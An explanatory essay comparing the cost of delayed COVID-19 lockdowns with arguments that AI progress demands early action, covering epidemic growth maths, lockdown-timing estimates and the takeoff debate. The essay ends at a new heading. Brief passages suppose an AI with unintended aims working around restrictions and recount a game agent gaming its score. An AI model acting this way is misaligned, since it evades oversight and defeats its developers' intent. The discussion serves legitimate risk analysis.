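# Does the COVID-19 lesson about delay apply to AI? Epidemic growth and AI growth compared

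## How delay multiplied the toll of COVID-19

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that spread from China to most of the world in the first months of 2020. With no vaccine and no proven treatment, governments could slow it mainly by keeping people apart, first through advice and then through lockdowns, which were legal orders to stay at home. In a fast-growing outbreak, taking those measures one week later could multiply the number of deaths several times over. Writers who want early action on artificial intelligence often cite this episode.

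### How one infection becomes many

A person with COVID-19 infects others, who infect others in turn. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimated that R in England was 2.8 before the population had any immunity or the government took any measures. At that value, one infection leads to about 3 more, which lead to 8, then 22, then 61. Because existing infections cause the new ones, the number of new infections rises with the number of existing ones.

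R counts steps in the chain of infection and leaves out how long each step takes. If a step takes four and a half days, an R of 2.8 means that infections double about every three days. To work in days directly, epidemiologists write

I(t) = I0·e^(rt)

where I0 is the number of new infections per day at the start, I(t) the number per day after t days, r the daily growth rate, and e the constant 2.718. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by r, so a doubling time of three days corresponds to an r of about 0.23. This is exponential growth, growth by a constant factor in each equal period.

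Exponential growth can look like almost nothing for weeks. A table in CEBM's *Exponential growth* (2020), an explainer from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford, lists the UK's confirmed cases, nearly all of them hospital patients at that stage. There were 11 by 23 February 2020, 47 by the end of the month and 12,647 by 23 March. A straight line through the logarithms of these counts gives a doubling time of 2.76 days for the whole period, so cases were doubling at the same rate in the quiet last week of February as in the alarming third week of March. Four more doublings, or about eleven days, would have produced more cases than the health service had beds.

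### What a week of waiting costs

Suppose that measures start on day t* and work well enough to turn growth into decline, so that daily infections now shrink at a rate s. Adding up the infections on the way up gives roughly I0·e^(rt*)/r. The way down begins from the level that the outbreak has reached, I0·e^(rt*), and adds I0·e^(rt*)/s. Together:

total infections ≈ I0·e^(rt*)·(1/r + 1/s)

The date the measures begin appears only in e^(rt*), which determines how many people a day are catching the disease at that point. The total number of infections, including those during the decline, is proportional to that daily number. A delay of d days therefore multiplies the whole toll by e^(rd), or 2^(d/T), where T is the doubling time.

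With a doubling time of three days, a week's delay multiplies the toll by 2^(7/3), or about five. An outbreak that would have infected 10,000 people infects 50,000 after one week's delay and 250,000 after two. The multiplier is much smaller when cases double more slowly. *The dangers of allowing exponential growth* (Yates, 2021) reports that sequenced cases of the Delta variant doubled roughly every week when it reached the UK in spring 2021. At that pace, a week's delay doubles the toll.

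Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tried something very close to this formula on England. They did without the usual epidemic model and estimated only the factor by which confirmed cases grew each day: about 1.21 at first, 1.06 once voluntary distancing had taken effect, and 0.96 under lockdown. Then they simulated the same sequence starting one or two weeks sooner. Growth of 1.21 a day compounds to 3.8 over a week, so the formula predicts 74% fewer cases for a start one week earlier and 93% fewer for two weeks. The simulations gave the same two figures. (The stretch of slow growth in the middle does not affect the ratio, because it moves along with everything else.)

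Their growth factors also imply that a government that acts at the peak still has most of its outbreak ahead of it. On the way up, r is about 0.19, so 1/r is about 5 days; on the way down, s is about 0.04, so 1/s is about 25 days. Leaving aside the slow middle stretch, more than four fifths of the infections come during the decline.

Delaying a lockdown also makes it longer, even when the aim is to spare people restrictions. Each day of growth at rate r takes r/s days of decline at rate s to undo. That is nearly five days on these numbers, so waiting a week should add about 33 days of restrictions. Arnold and colleagues estimated that acting a week earlier in March 2020 would have cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

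### Estimates for the United States and England

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University made the best-known American estimate in 2020. They modelled transmission in 3,142 US counties, linked by commuting and other travel, and fitted the model to reported cases and deaths up to 3 May. This gave them daily transmission rates from 15 March, when distancing spread across the country. They then reran the model with those rates starting a week earlier, on 8 March. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections* reported that the earlier start would have avoided 601,667 confirmed cases and 32,335 deaths nationwide by 3 May. More than half of those deaths, 16,950, were in the New York metropolitan area.

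The prominent estimate of what delay did in England comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the public inquiry into the country's handling of the pandemic, which published its Module 2 report on political decision-making in November 2025. The UK government advised social distancing on 16 March 2020 and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. According to the announcement of the report, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), locking down a week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

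That number is based on a model by Knock and colleagues of care homes, hospitals and the wider community in each of England's seven health service regions. They fitted it to data on deaths, hospital admissions, tests and antibody surveys, and estimated 48,600 deaths in the first wave. They estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400), and that locking down a week later would have increased them to 132,800.

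The Inquiry's summary put this too firmly. The Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the claim that modelling had "established" the figure in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*. It had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the scenario started both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier. The Inquiry's secretary conceded the point about wording in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, but kept the finding that lockdown should have come a week sooner.

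People had begun to keep their distance before the law required it, and nobody can say exactly how much this contributed to the downturn in infections. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, worked backwards from dates of death and concluded that fatal infections were probably already falling before the full UK lockdown.

The last column below turns each estimate into the factor by which the actual week of delay multiplied the toll.

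| Estimate | Outcome counted | Reduction if measures came a week earlier | Implied cost of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia team, United States | Deaths to 3 May 2020 | 49% | ×2.0 |
| Columbia team, New York area | Deaths to 3 May 2020 | 78% | ×4.5 |
| Knock and colleagues, England | Deaths to 1 July 2020 | 48% | ×1.9 |
| Arnold and colleagues, England | Confirmed cases to 1 June 2020 | 74% | ×3.9 |

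The textbook factor of five is therefore just above the top of the range. The two English estimates cover the same week but differ by a factor of two, a fair indication of how much the result depends on the model. Estimates from elsewhere are towards the upper end. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* cites a German study in which shifting the start of distancing by five days changed cumulative cases at least threefold. It also cites a study of China in which introducing measures five days late rather than five days early raised the number of cases from 40,991 to 351,874. Both work out at about a factor of four and a half per week. A week's delay in March 2020 probably multiplied the toll by two to five, depending on how fast the local outbreak was growing.

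### Why the waves ended

An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1, because each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average. Knock and colleagues estimated an R of 0.68 for the middle of England's first lockdown. At that value, 100 infections lead to 68 more, then 46, then 31, and so on. People keep falling ill for weeks, but the total levels off at 100/(1 − 0.68), or about 310 infections including the first 100.

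R can fall because people meet less, or because fewer of the people they meet can still catch the disease. Slowing from the second cause is called saturation. In the simplest model, R is its starting value multiplied by the share of the population still susceptible, so an R that starts at 2.8 drops below 1 once about 64% of people are immune. England was far below that level in 2020. Knock and colleagues estimated that by early December, the share of people who had ever caught the virus ranged from 8% in the South West to 22% in London. They concluded that changed behaviour ended the first wave and that immunity played a minimal part.

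By the second lockdown, in November 2020, enough people were immune to affect whether infections rose or fell. Schools stayed open, contacts fell by less than in the first lockdown, and R came to 0.88. The same team estimated that without immunity from the spring, R would have been about 1.05 and infections would have kept rising slowly. *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths* (Davies, Barnard and colleagues, 2021) projected that in most English regions enough people had now had the virus to hold R near or below 1, provided that local restrictions stayed in place. Then the more transmissible Alpha variant drove cases up again, and the government imposed a third lockdown in January 2021, when vaccination was just under way. When Omicron arrived the following winter, vaccines and past infection provided much of the protection that lockdowns had provided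 before, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* still counts more than 30,000 deaths with COVID-19 in the UK between November 2021 and June 2022.

Saturation also limits the delay formula, which assumes that nearly everyone is still susceptible. Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, writes in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that the worst case presented to the UK's governments in early 2020 was infection of up to 80% of the population. Near that level, another week of delay changes little, because most people who could catch the disease already have. In March 2020 infections were still far below it, so saturation did little to slow their growth.

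### When delay multiplies and when it only adds

Much of the harm from delay came from how fast infections grew. Had they doubled every six months, a week's delay would have raised the toll by about 3%, and governments could have used that week to learn more. They did not have that option when infections were doubling every three days. The modelling paper *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* states that an epidemic growing this quickly leaves "effectively no time to learn about the disease" before a decision is due. Governments' information was also out of date. If infections double every three days and take twelve days to appear in the records, the true daily number of infections is sixteen times the recorded one.

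Delay mattered much more because each infection could cause others. If a polluted well sickens 100 people a day, closing it a week late sickens 700 more, but those cases don't cause further ones. In an epidemic, preventing an infection in early March also prevents the infections that would have descended from it. If numbers grow fivefold each week, every one infection a day at the start becomes about 25 a day two weeks later.

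Deaths rose nearly in proportion to infections. An infected person's risk of dying ranged from very low for the young to an estimated 23% for care home residents, but the average across England changed far less than the number of infections did. Knock and colleagues estimate that it fell from 1.00% at the start of the first wave to 0.79% at the end. They attribute the fall to better treatment and less pressure on hospitals, which suggests that overfull wards had made the disease deadlier. If anything, deaths rose a little faster than infections when the outbreak was at its worst. A forecast of infections could therefore also be used to forecast deaths a few weeks later.

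The formula also applies only when the measures reverse the growth. According to Arnold and colleagues, voluntary distancing alone cut growth from 21% a day to 6%, at which infections still double every twelve days. If nothing stronger had followed and people had not changed their habits further, starting earlier would mostly have postponed the epidemic. Lockdown brought R below 1, so imposing it when the outbreak was a fifth of the size would have kept the outbreak about a fifth as large.

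It stayed there only while people kept apart. Most people were still susceptible after the first wave, and the epidemic began growing again in the autumn. Knock and colleagues caution that an earlier first lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came earlier. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* noted that the Inquiry's report does not suggest that the toll of the whole pandemic, 227,000 deaths in the UK, would have been lower with an earlier lockdown. Still, people whose infections were delayed from the spring of 2020 to the summer of 2021 had access to better treatment, and many had been vaccinated by then.

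## The case that the pandemic lesson applies to AI

People who apply the pandemic lesson to AI start from one of two observations about early 2020. The first is that most governments had weeks of warning and didn't act on it. The second is that anyone could see what was coming by extending the curve of infections, but few people did so. Both lead them to advise acting early on AI, but the first would still matter if nothing in AI grew exponentially.

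### Governments that had time to prepare

Victoria Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) made the argument from governments while the first wave was still under way. Krakovna is an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. "Takeoff" means the transition from limited AI to general AI that transforms the world, which could happen suddenly (a fast takeoff) or over years (a slow one). Krakovna uses the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently takes more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than any in economic history.

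Many researchers find a slow takeoff reassuring because it would give people time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that they have a problem. Krakovna answers that the pandemic offered all of these opportunities and that most of the world's institutions wasted them.

Governments had experience of earlier epidemics such as SARS, but those lessons did not carry over to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. General AI may likewise differ from earlier systems in ways that make the methods developed for them ineffective. Experts had been predicting a coronavirus outbreak for years, and Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China. Most did not use that time to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity, although these were cheap precautions against a widely recognised danger. Krakovna takes this failure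 as a bad sign for AI, where the danger is less tangible.

Agreement about the threat also came late. In March 2020 people were still calling the virus "just like the flu", so anyone who wanted to respond in time had to act before there was a consensus and risk looking hysterical. Krakovna expects the same with AI, because sceptics could keep dismissing each new advance as not being real AI until general AI arrives. She concludes only that, unless institutions improve, it is unclear that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one.

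She later added two examples of governments acting too late. The UK delayed its response to the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas", and several countries banned travel to keep Omicron out when it was already spreading inside them. But she also noted that governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions could learn from small AI disasters how to handle larger ones.

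In the discussion under the post, she said she was not very confident in the analogy. She wrote that the response of early 2020 best matches a takeoff lasting months, while the general lack of readiness before 2020 best matches one lasting years. On that reading, the closer precedent for a slow takeoff is the decade or more in which governments could have stockpiled masks and did not, rather than the lost week of March 2020.

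### Extending the curve

Julian Schrittwieser based his case on growth curves in "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", a September 2025 essay. He works at the AI company Anthropic and earlier helped build the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he was answering people who thought that AI progress had stalled and that the industry was a bubble. This reminded him of the first weeks of COVID-19, when the scale of the pandemic was already "obvious from extrapolating the exponential trends" but most politicians and journalists had not yet recognized it. He presented results from several sets of tests in which AI was still improving exponentially.

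The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* describes a similar comparison by the philosopher William MacAskill. Early in 2020, news reports said that the virus had infected only 300 people outside China and that alarm was premature. If infections double every three days, 300 become about 300,000 in a month. The post applies this reasoning to the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which it assumes doubles twice a year. At that rate, the length would double twenty times in ten years, growing by a factor of about a million.

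The comparison reached a mass audience in February 2026 through *Something Big Is Happening* (2026) by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup. In the shortened version that Fortune printed, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Shumer asks readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. About three weeks later, he writes, the world had changed. He thinks the public is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of "something much, much bigger than Covid".

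Much of Shumer's evidence is personal. He describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and returns to find the app built and tested. He also cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The full essay adds measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. Shumer says the time horizon doubles every four to seven months and that the pace has recently increased. In a reply that Fortune also published, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed about how quickly AI now completes long tasks but called most of the rest irresponsible.

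People who follow AI for a living have made the kind of mistake these essays describe. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which skilled forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that progress beat their predictions, that it did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and that AI experts underestimated it by even more than the forecasters. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher revisits forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January. The software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative by February.

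But forecasters can be too cautious for many reasons. Scores on MATH and MMLU cannot go above 100%, so a low guess about them doesn't prove that the forecaster misunderstood compound growth. COVID is also an outbreak in which the people who were alarmed turned out to be right. SARS spread from person to person in 2003 too, but health authorities stopped it at about 8,000 cases. People who extended the COVID curve in February 2020 were right partly because they knew what was driving it. Each case caused several more, and almost everyone could still catch the disease.

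### How badly people judge exponential growth

Psychologists have studied exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast a compounding quantity will grow, since the 1970s. The pandemic let them study it in people's judgments about the spread of a disease that affected everyone.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days, and they underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7% on average. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they had noticed that the numbers were large but treated the growth as close to linear.

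The other two experiments tested ways to correct the error. Participants who read a short reminder that cases were doubling every three days drew a more accurate curve and supported social distancing more than a control group did. In the last experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Half of them first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who predicted the number directly, and they were also more in favour of distancing and lockdown. The evidence on support is weaker than the evidence on estimates. If the corrections had no effect on opinions, chance would produce differences as large as these about one time in forty or fifty. A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, also found that teaching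 people about exponential growth reduced the bias and raised approval of the measures.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested whether the way growth is described affects people's estimates of it. On 25 and 26 March 2020, they told 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities in fields such as law, medicine and architecture, about an imaginary country with 974 infections and asked what the situation would be after 30 days. One group read daily growth rates and the other read the equivalent doubling times. Participants had to answer by intuition, without a calculator.

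| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, growth rate given | Median answer, doubling time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days of slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases after 30 days of fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Infections avoided by slowing the fast growth to the slow growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

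Students did worst on the last question. Those who read growth rates typically saw less than 1% of the benefit of slowing the outbreak. Their errors on the first two questions could not fully explain this underestimate, which Schonger and Sele call mitigation bias. More than four fifths of the participants believed that most others had guessed too low, but knowing about the problem did little to prevent the error.

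If these results transfer to AI, they apply more to long forecasts than to short ones. With a doubling time of seven months, there are about three and a half doublings in two years. The slow outbreak in the experiment doubled about as many times, and students who knew its doubling time judged it about right. Their typical guess fell short by a factor of four only after ten doublings, which would take AI almost six years at this rate. METR already publishes its trend as a doubling time, the format that misleads people less.

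Nobody seems to have asked people to extend an actual AI trend. The nearest attempt is *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a dissertation with six studies of Americans recruited online. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers would be able to do various things, four of which computers could already do. The median answers for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030. For example, most participants thought that a computer would first beat a professional poker player in 2020 or later, though one had done so earlier in 2017. These answers show that participants were unaware of some of what AI could already do, but not whether they would misjudge a growth curve.

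Meikle also expected the public to predict slower progress than AI experts did, but participants predicted faster progress. The typical participant gave machines an even chance of doing most human jobs by 2040, while the experts' date was 2045. For passing an hour-long Turing test, in which a computer must pass for human in conversation, the dates were 2030 and 2040. The experts had answered several years earlier, and they may have been too cautious. The one study that measured exponential growth bias directly used questions about a bank deposit. Participants badly underestimated the deposit's growth, and every one of them guessed too low when the interest was 50% for 40 years.

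The dissertation's evidence for wishful thinking is stronger. In one study, participants chose how intelligent computers were compared with humans and how fast computers were improving, then saw what their answers implied for 50 years later. They agreed with the result less than a second group who made the same choices about computers and chimpanzees. The gap was small, 4.29 against 4.54 on a seven-point scale, and was wider among those who had chosen fast growth. Meikle later published a paper on these questions with Bryan Bonner. The University of Kansas' announcement of that paper, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024), describes two experiments with several hundred participants and reports the same reluctance to accept unwelcome results of a growth rate that people had predicted themselves.

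Even a well-established bias would explain only why people might overlook exponential growth in AI. It would not show whether AI grows exponentially or what anyone should do about it.

### The inference in four premises

Shumer draws mostly personal conclusions: pay for the best model, practise with it for an hour a day and build up some savings. Schrittwieser set out to show that progress had not stalled. To get from their curves to the lesson that governments drew from March 2020, that waiting is far more expensive than it looks, an argument needs four premises:

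1. Something in AI multiplies by a steady or rising factor in each equal period.
2. That growth feeds itself, as infected people cause new infections.
3. Harm rises along with whatever is growing.
4. Acting later costs more or achieves less.

Many quantities could satisfy the first premise. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits exponential curves to several measures of AI and compares their doubling times with the two years of Moore's law, the trend in the number of transistors on a chip. In one of these curves, capability doubles every seven months, so it more than triples each year. If that trend continued to 2030, AI systems would be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The paper leaves open whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

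The second premise is that existing AI does much of the work of building its successors. If so, a restriction now also slows later progress, just as preventing one infection prevents those that would have followed. If AI improved only because investors supplied more money each year, blocking one model would have little further effect, since the money would go into another. Shumer points to GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI programming model that was "instrumental in creating itself". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) relies on a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors that by 2027 AI and research would be speeding each other up.

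For COVID-19 the third premise was close to a measured fact, since deaths rose nearly in proportion to infections. AI has no such ratio, and the people who make the comparison have different harms in mind. Shumer writes mainly about lost jobs, which could mount gradually as AI improves. Krakovna writes about general AI, where the worst harm might be absent for years and then arrive all at once. A delay could then add almost no harm or almost all of it, depending on whether it ended before or after that point.

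The fourth premise concerns the remedy. In March 2020, the epidemic doubled about two and a third times a week. The time horizons that Shumer cites take between nine and sixteen months to double that many times, so the AI equivalent of locking down a week late would be waiting about a year. A government could learn something useful in that time, and might reasonably wait if it expected to have a better policy at the end. In 2020 there was wide agreement that keeping people apart would slow the virus, but there is no comparable agreement on a remedy for AI.

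Krakovna's argument requires less than this, only that the danger arrive within years and grow faster than institutions respond. It would still hold if the second premise were false.

### Why AI could be worse than an epidemic

A stronger view is that the comparison with COVID-19 makes the problem look too easy. Shumer argues that AI will be "much, much bigger than Covid" because it is improving at every kind of mental work at once, so displaced workers will find it improving at whatever they retrain for. Another argument is that epidemics have natural brakes that AI lacks.

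Recovery is one thing that slows an epidemic. Most people with COVID-19 stop being infectious within a couple of weeks, so if they infect few others in that time, the outbreak dies out. A trained AI model is a file of numbers that does not wear out, so if every developer stopped training tomorrow, existing models would keep all their abilities.

The formula for the cost of delay shows what this changes. Its 1/s term covered the decline, when daily infections were shrinking. A halt to AI development would freeze the level without lowering it. Suppose that AI does harm each day in proportion to its level, which starts at K0 and grows at a rate r until a halt on day t*. Over the following H days the total is

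total harm ≈ K0·e^(rt*)·(1/r + H)

H replaces 1/s, and it keeps increasing for as long as the models stay in use. England's infections took months to fall after the lockdown, but on these assumptions, a government that halts AI development late has to live with the higher level indefinitely.

The assumptions are strong, because companies can switch off a model that runs on their own servers, and people may learn to defend themselves against a model that no longer improves. But companies cannot switch off an open-weight model, because anyone can download and copy its trained parameters.

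An epidemic also slows as it runs out of people to infect. When one company buys AI, other companies can still buy it, and they may want it more because a competitor has it. The number of users must level off once everyone who wants AI has it, but that does not limit what the models can do. Shortages of chips or electricity might limit it, and companies are spending heavily to overcome them.

Epidemics also slow down because hardly anyone gains from being infected. In March 2020, fear kept people at home and slowed the virus even before lockdown. Alarm about AI can have the opposite effect. Shumer tells readers who believe his warning to buy a subscription for $20 a month, and says that their biggest advantage is "simply being early". Readers who follow this advice become paying customers of the companies that train the next model.

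The last difference is that a capable AI system might work around the measures against it. Viruses adapt too, as the Alpha variant showed, but only through chance mutations that spread better. An AI system with aims that its developers did not intend could anticipate a restriction and plan for it. It might also have human help. One reader of Krakovna's post predicted that AI risk would become a party-political issue and that dangerous systems would easily find allies to obstruct a response. This is the most speculative part of the stronger view because, unlike a model's persistence and the profits from selling it, it depends on a system having such aims and the skill to pursue them.

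Another reply to the post argued that a slow takeoff might be worse than a fast one. In a fast takeoff, the first powerful system quickly leaves all others behind. If its developers have aligned it, meaning it reliably does what they intend, it may be able to keep dangerous rivals in check. In a slow takeoff, its lead matters less, and developers who skip the extra work that safety probably requires have an advantage. Institutions would then have to prevent unaligned systems, or shut them down quickly, for long enough that aligned ones could get ahead. This would be harder than a lockdown, and it would fall to the kind of institutions that, according to Krakovna, failed to stock up on masks.

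## The case that the pandemic lesson does not apply

Most people who reject the comparison with COVID-19 agree that AI is improving quickly. Some think governments have far longer to respond than they had in 2020. Others think better models take years or decades to change how people live and work.

### Two months or several years

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who ran the weekly Alignment Newsletter, was one of the first to reply to Krakovna. He argued in the newsletter in June 2020, and at more length in a comment under Krakovna's post, that a slow takeoff should be easier to handle than the pandemic.

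Shah's simplest argument was that institutions would have more time to act on AI. Most took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for the virus, but Shah expected the important decisions about AI to stretch over several years. The growth rates support this argument. Infections that double every three days double twenty times in two months. At one doubling every seven months, the time horizons of AI models would take more than eleven years to double that many times, so an institution that reliably acted within two months would be quick enough.

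But institutions moved in two months because they faced an obvious emergency. Shah himself thought that AI might never produce one, and that warning signs might not lead to action on the most serious risks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who are wary of emergency measures on AI, were still waiting for concrete US federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety research.

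Shah also expected the effects of misalignment, or AI with unintended aims, to get much worse as systems became more powerful, but its causes to stay much the same. Researchers could therefore find and fix those causes in weaker systems. By contrast, he thought COVID-19 had brought problems that recent epidemics had not. In those epidemics, a country short of masks could have bought them from a country with no outbreak, but in 2020 almost every country was short.

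Another commenter found it surprising that an unprecedented technology would bring fewer new problems than a virus, and added that much of what went wrong in 2020 was not new. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hampered efforts to expand testing. Hospitals did not start reusing protective equipment when they could see that they would have to within a month. Governments put off lockdowns for three weeks after simple arithmetic had shown the need for them. Shah agreed and edited his comment to say that institutions had also failed at known problems, so novelty could not explain away the failure. He kept his other two arguments, about time and about prevention.

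Another objection was that weaker systems may not show every problem. For example, an AI system might learn to value humans and then come to understand the world in terms of atoms. It is unclear what the system would value after that, and no existing system had failed in this way. Shah answered that people have gone through the same change in how they understand the world, and that AI systems would go through it before they became as general as people.

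The two then disagreed about what it means to have met a problem already. In one boat-racing game, an AI system trained to maximise its score could circle to collect turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. The narrow reading is that this is a flaw in one level of one game, and fixing it helps with nothing else. The broad reading is that AI systems sometimes fail to do what people want, and fixing that would mean solving the whole alignment problem. Shah did not know how to take the disagreement further. His argument depends on researchers finding lessons between these extremes. Health authorities failed to do this when they prepared for another SARS and then faced a virus that people could spread without having symptoms.

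Finally, Shah pointed out that the aim with AI is prevention. Developers can decline to deploy a misaligned system, but nobody can decline to have a new virus. If alignment turned out to be impossible, he thought, people could agree not to build powerful AI at all. Largely for that reason, he put the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80%, and probably below 50%. (These are not cheerful numbers, but he was arguing with people more pessimistic than himself.)

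Krakovna replied that governments can prevent pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. Shah agreed that they can make pandemics rarer. He said the fair comparison was with what governments did before anyone had heard of COVID-19, and he wasn't sure they had done badly given what they knew then.

Prevention also has to work at every company that could build a dangerous system. One commenter expected several companies to have similar technology in the last two years before the transition, with only some of them as cautious as New Zealand and Singapore had been about the virus. New Zealand could protect its own people by closing its border even while other countries failed, but a careful AI company has no comparable way to protect people from a careless competitor's system.

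### Whether anyone could miss it

Another commenter on the same post argued that the pandemic looks more like a fast takeoff than a slow one, because the virus was absent from people's lives until early 2020 and then dominated them within weeks. In a slow takeoff, AI would do a great deal of valuable work before anything drastic happened, and people would notice it as easily as they notice cars. The threat from COVID-19 was harder to see, since it took months of careful data analysis to show that the disease was worse than seasonal flu, and most of the people it killed were old, a group whose deaths cause less alarm than they should. Institutions that mishandled the pandemic might therefore cope better with a slow AI takeoff.

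Others answered that pandemics were nothing new in 2020, because outbreaks of swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had been warnings in the previous two decades. Krakovna accepted that the gradual growth of AI's abilities was a reason for optimism, but she doubted that seeing AI everywhere would make people worry about what came next. If every home had a general-purpose robot, she wrote, some owners would notice that theirs was not trying to take over the world and conclude that the fears were overblown.

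Experience since then supports her on at least part of this. John Coogan, who presents the technology talk show TBPN, argued against the comparison in *AI Is Not Covid*, a reply to Shumer. He wrote that by February 2026 anyone could try a chatbot, yet many people still judged AI by the six-fingered hands and invented facts of older models.

Even if the pandemic resembles a fast takeoff more closely than a slow one, its lessons would still apply to a fast one, and a government that doesn't know which kind to expect can't ignore them.

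### No case count and no fatality rate

In March 2020, nearly every government, company and household realised within weeks that COVID-19 was the main thing happening in the world. In *What will March 2020 for AI look like?*, a talk at a forecasting conference in June, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2024) asked whether AI would have such a moment. He and his audience came up with several reasons why it might not.

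One objection was that "exponential" means little unless we know what is growing. For COVID-19 it was the number of people infected, which anyone could understand and had reason to fear. No measure of AI seemed equally obvious. People who extend AI's growth curves can answer that several measures are rising at once, but none of them is a count of people harmed.

Another argument was that the pandemic affected everybody immediately, because lockdown changed ordinary life and most people expected to catch the virus sooner or later. AI has no such immediate effect on everybody, so the public may never feel that there is an emergency. Patel mentioned self-driving cars, which caused great excitement when companies were first training them and much less once they were on the road.

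This difference can also make early action easier. One listener thought that AI was still at the stage COVID-19 had reached in January 2020, when most of the outbreak was in Wuhan. Governments needed to write emergency plans and talk to each other then, but they didn't yet need to ask anything of the average American. Rules for a handful of frontier developers would disrupt far fewer lives than a lockdown. But people who have nothing to do themselves may not press their government to act.

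A listener argued that governments contain Ebola because it is so deadly, and would do the same with AI if they agreed that it was as likely to kill. Patel objected that a country gains nothing from Ebola but might gain a great deal from being the first to build general AI. Patel added that Ebola's fatality rate is public, and people may argue about it but not by orders of magnitude, whereas estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously. Commenters on Krakovna's post also differed widely. One took 1–10% to be the usual estimate among prominent researchers, and another put the chance that unaligned AI would end civilisation at around 75%.

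Such disagreement makes burdensome measures hard to negotiate, but it is weak evidence of how large the risk is. A known fatality rate also does not guarantee a response. A doctor who worked in a New York emergency department at the peak of the first wave told Patel that everyone in the city seemed to know somebody who had died, and that plenty of people still ignored the rules. She doubted that a deadlier virus would have changed this.

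One audience member doubted the comparison between COVID-19 and AI. He said forecasters can use past events as a guide when there is a track record of similar cases, but COVID-19 is a single event that resembles AI in some ways and not in others. He preferred to ask officials how their jobs work. Someone replied that the pandemic was recent and had shown how those same officials behave in an emergency. The pandemic is therefore quite good evidence about institutions, even if it can't be used to predict how fast AI will grow.

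Patel thought that the answer depended on whether AI would soon speed up its own development. He did not find the arguments for this convincing and expected a more drawn-out process than in March 2020. If he was wrong, the pandemic comparison would fit best, but the warning signs would also be hardest to see. A company whose models could improve their successors would use them for that instead of selling them, and outsiders might notice only that its researchers had gone quiet and that electricity bills had jumped. During COVID-19, anyone could at least read the case counts.

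Patel later came closer to accepting the comparison. In *Something's Coming*, the screenwriter John August (2025) quotes him as saying, around the turn of the year, that AI had reached the equivalent of late February 2020. August agrees that the news is about to break but adds that something big need not be a catastrophe.

### Infections follow an S-curve

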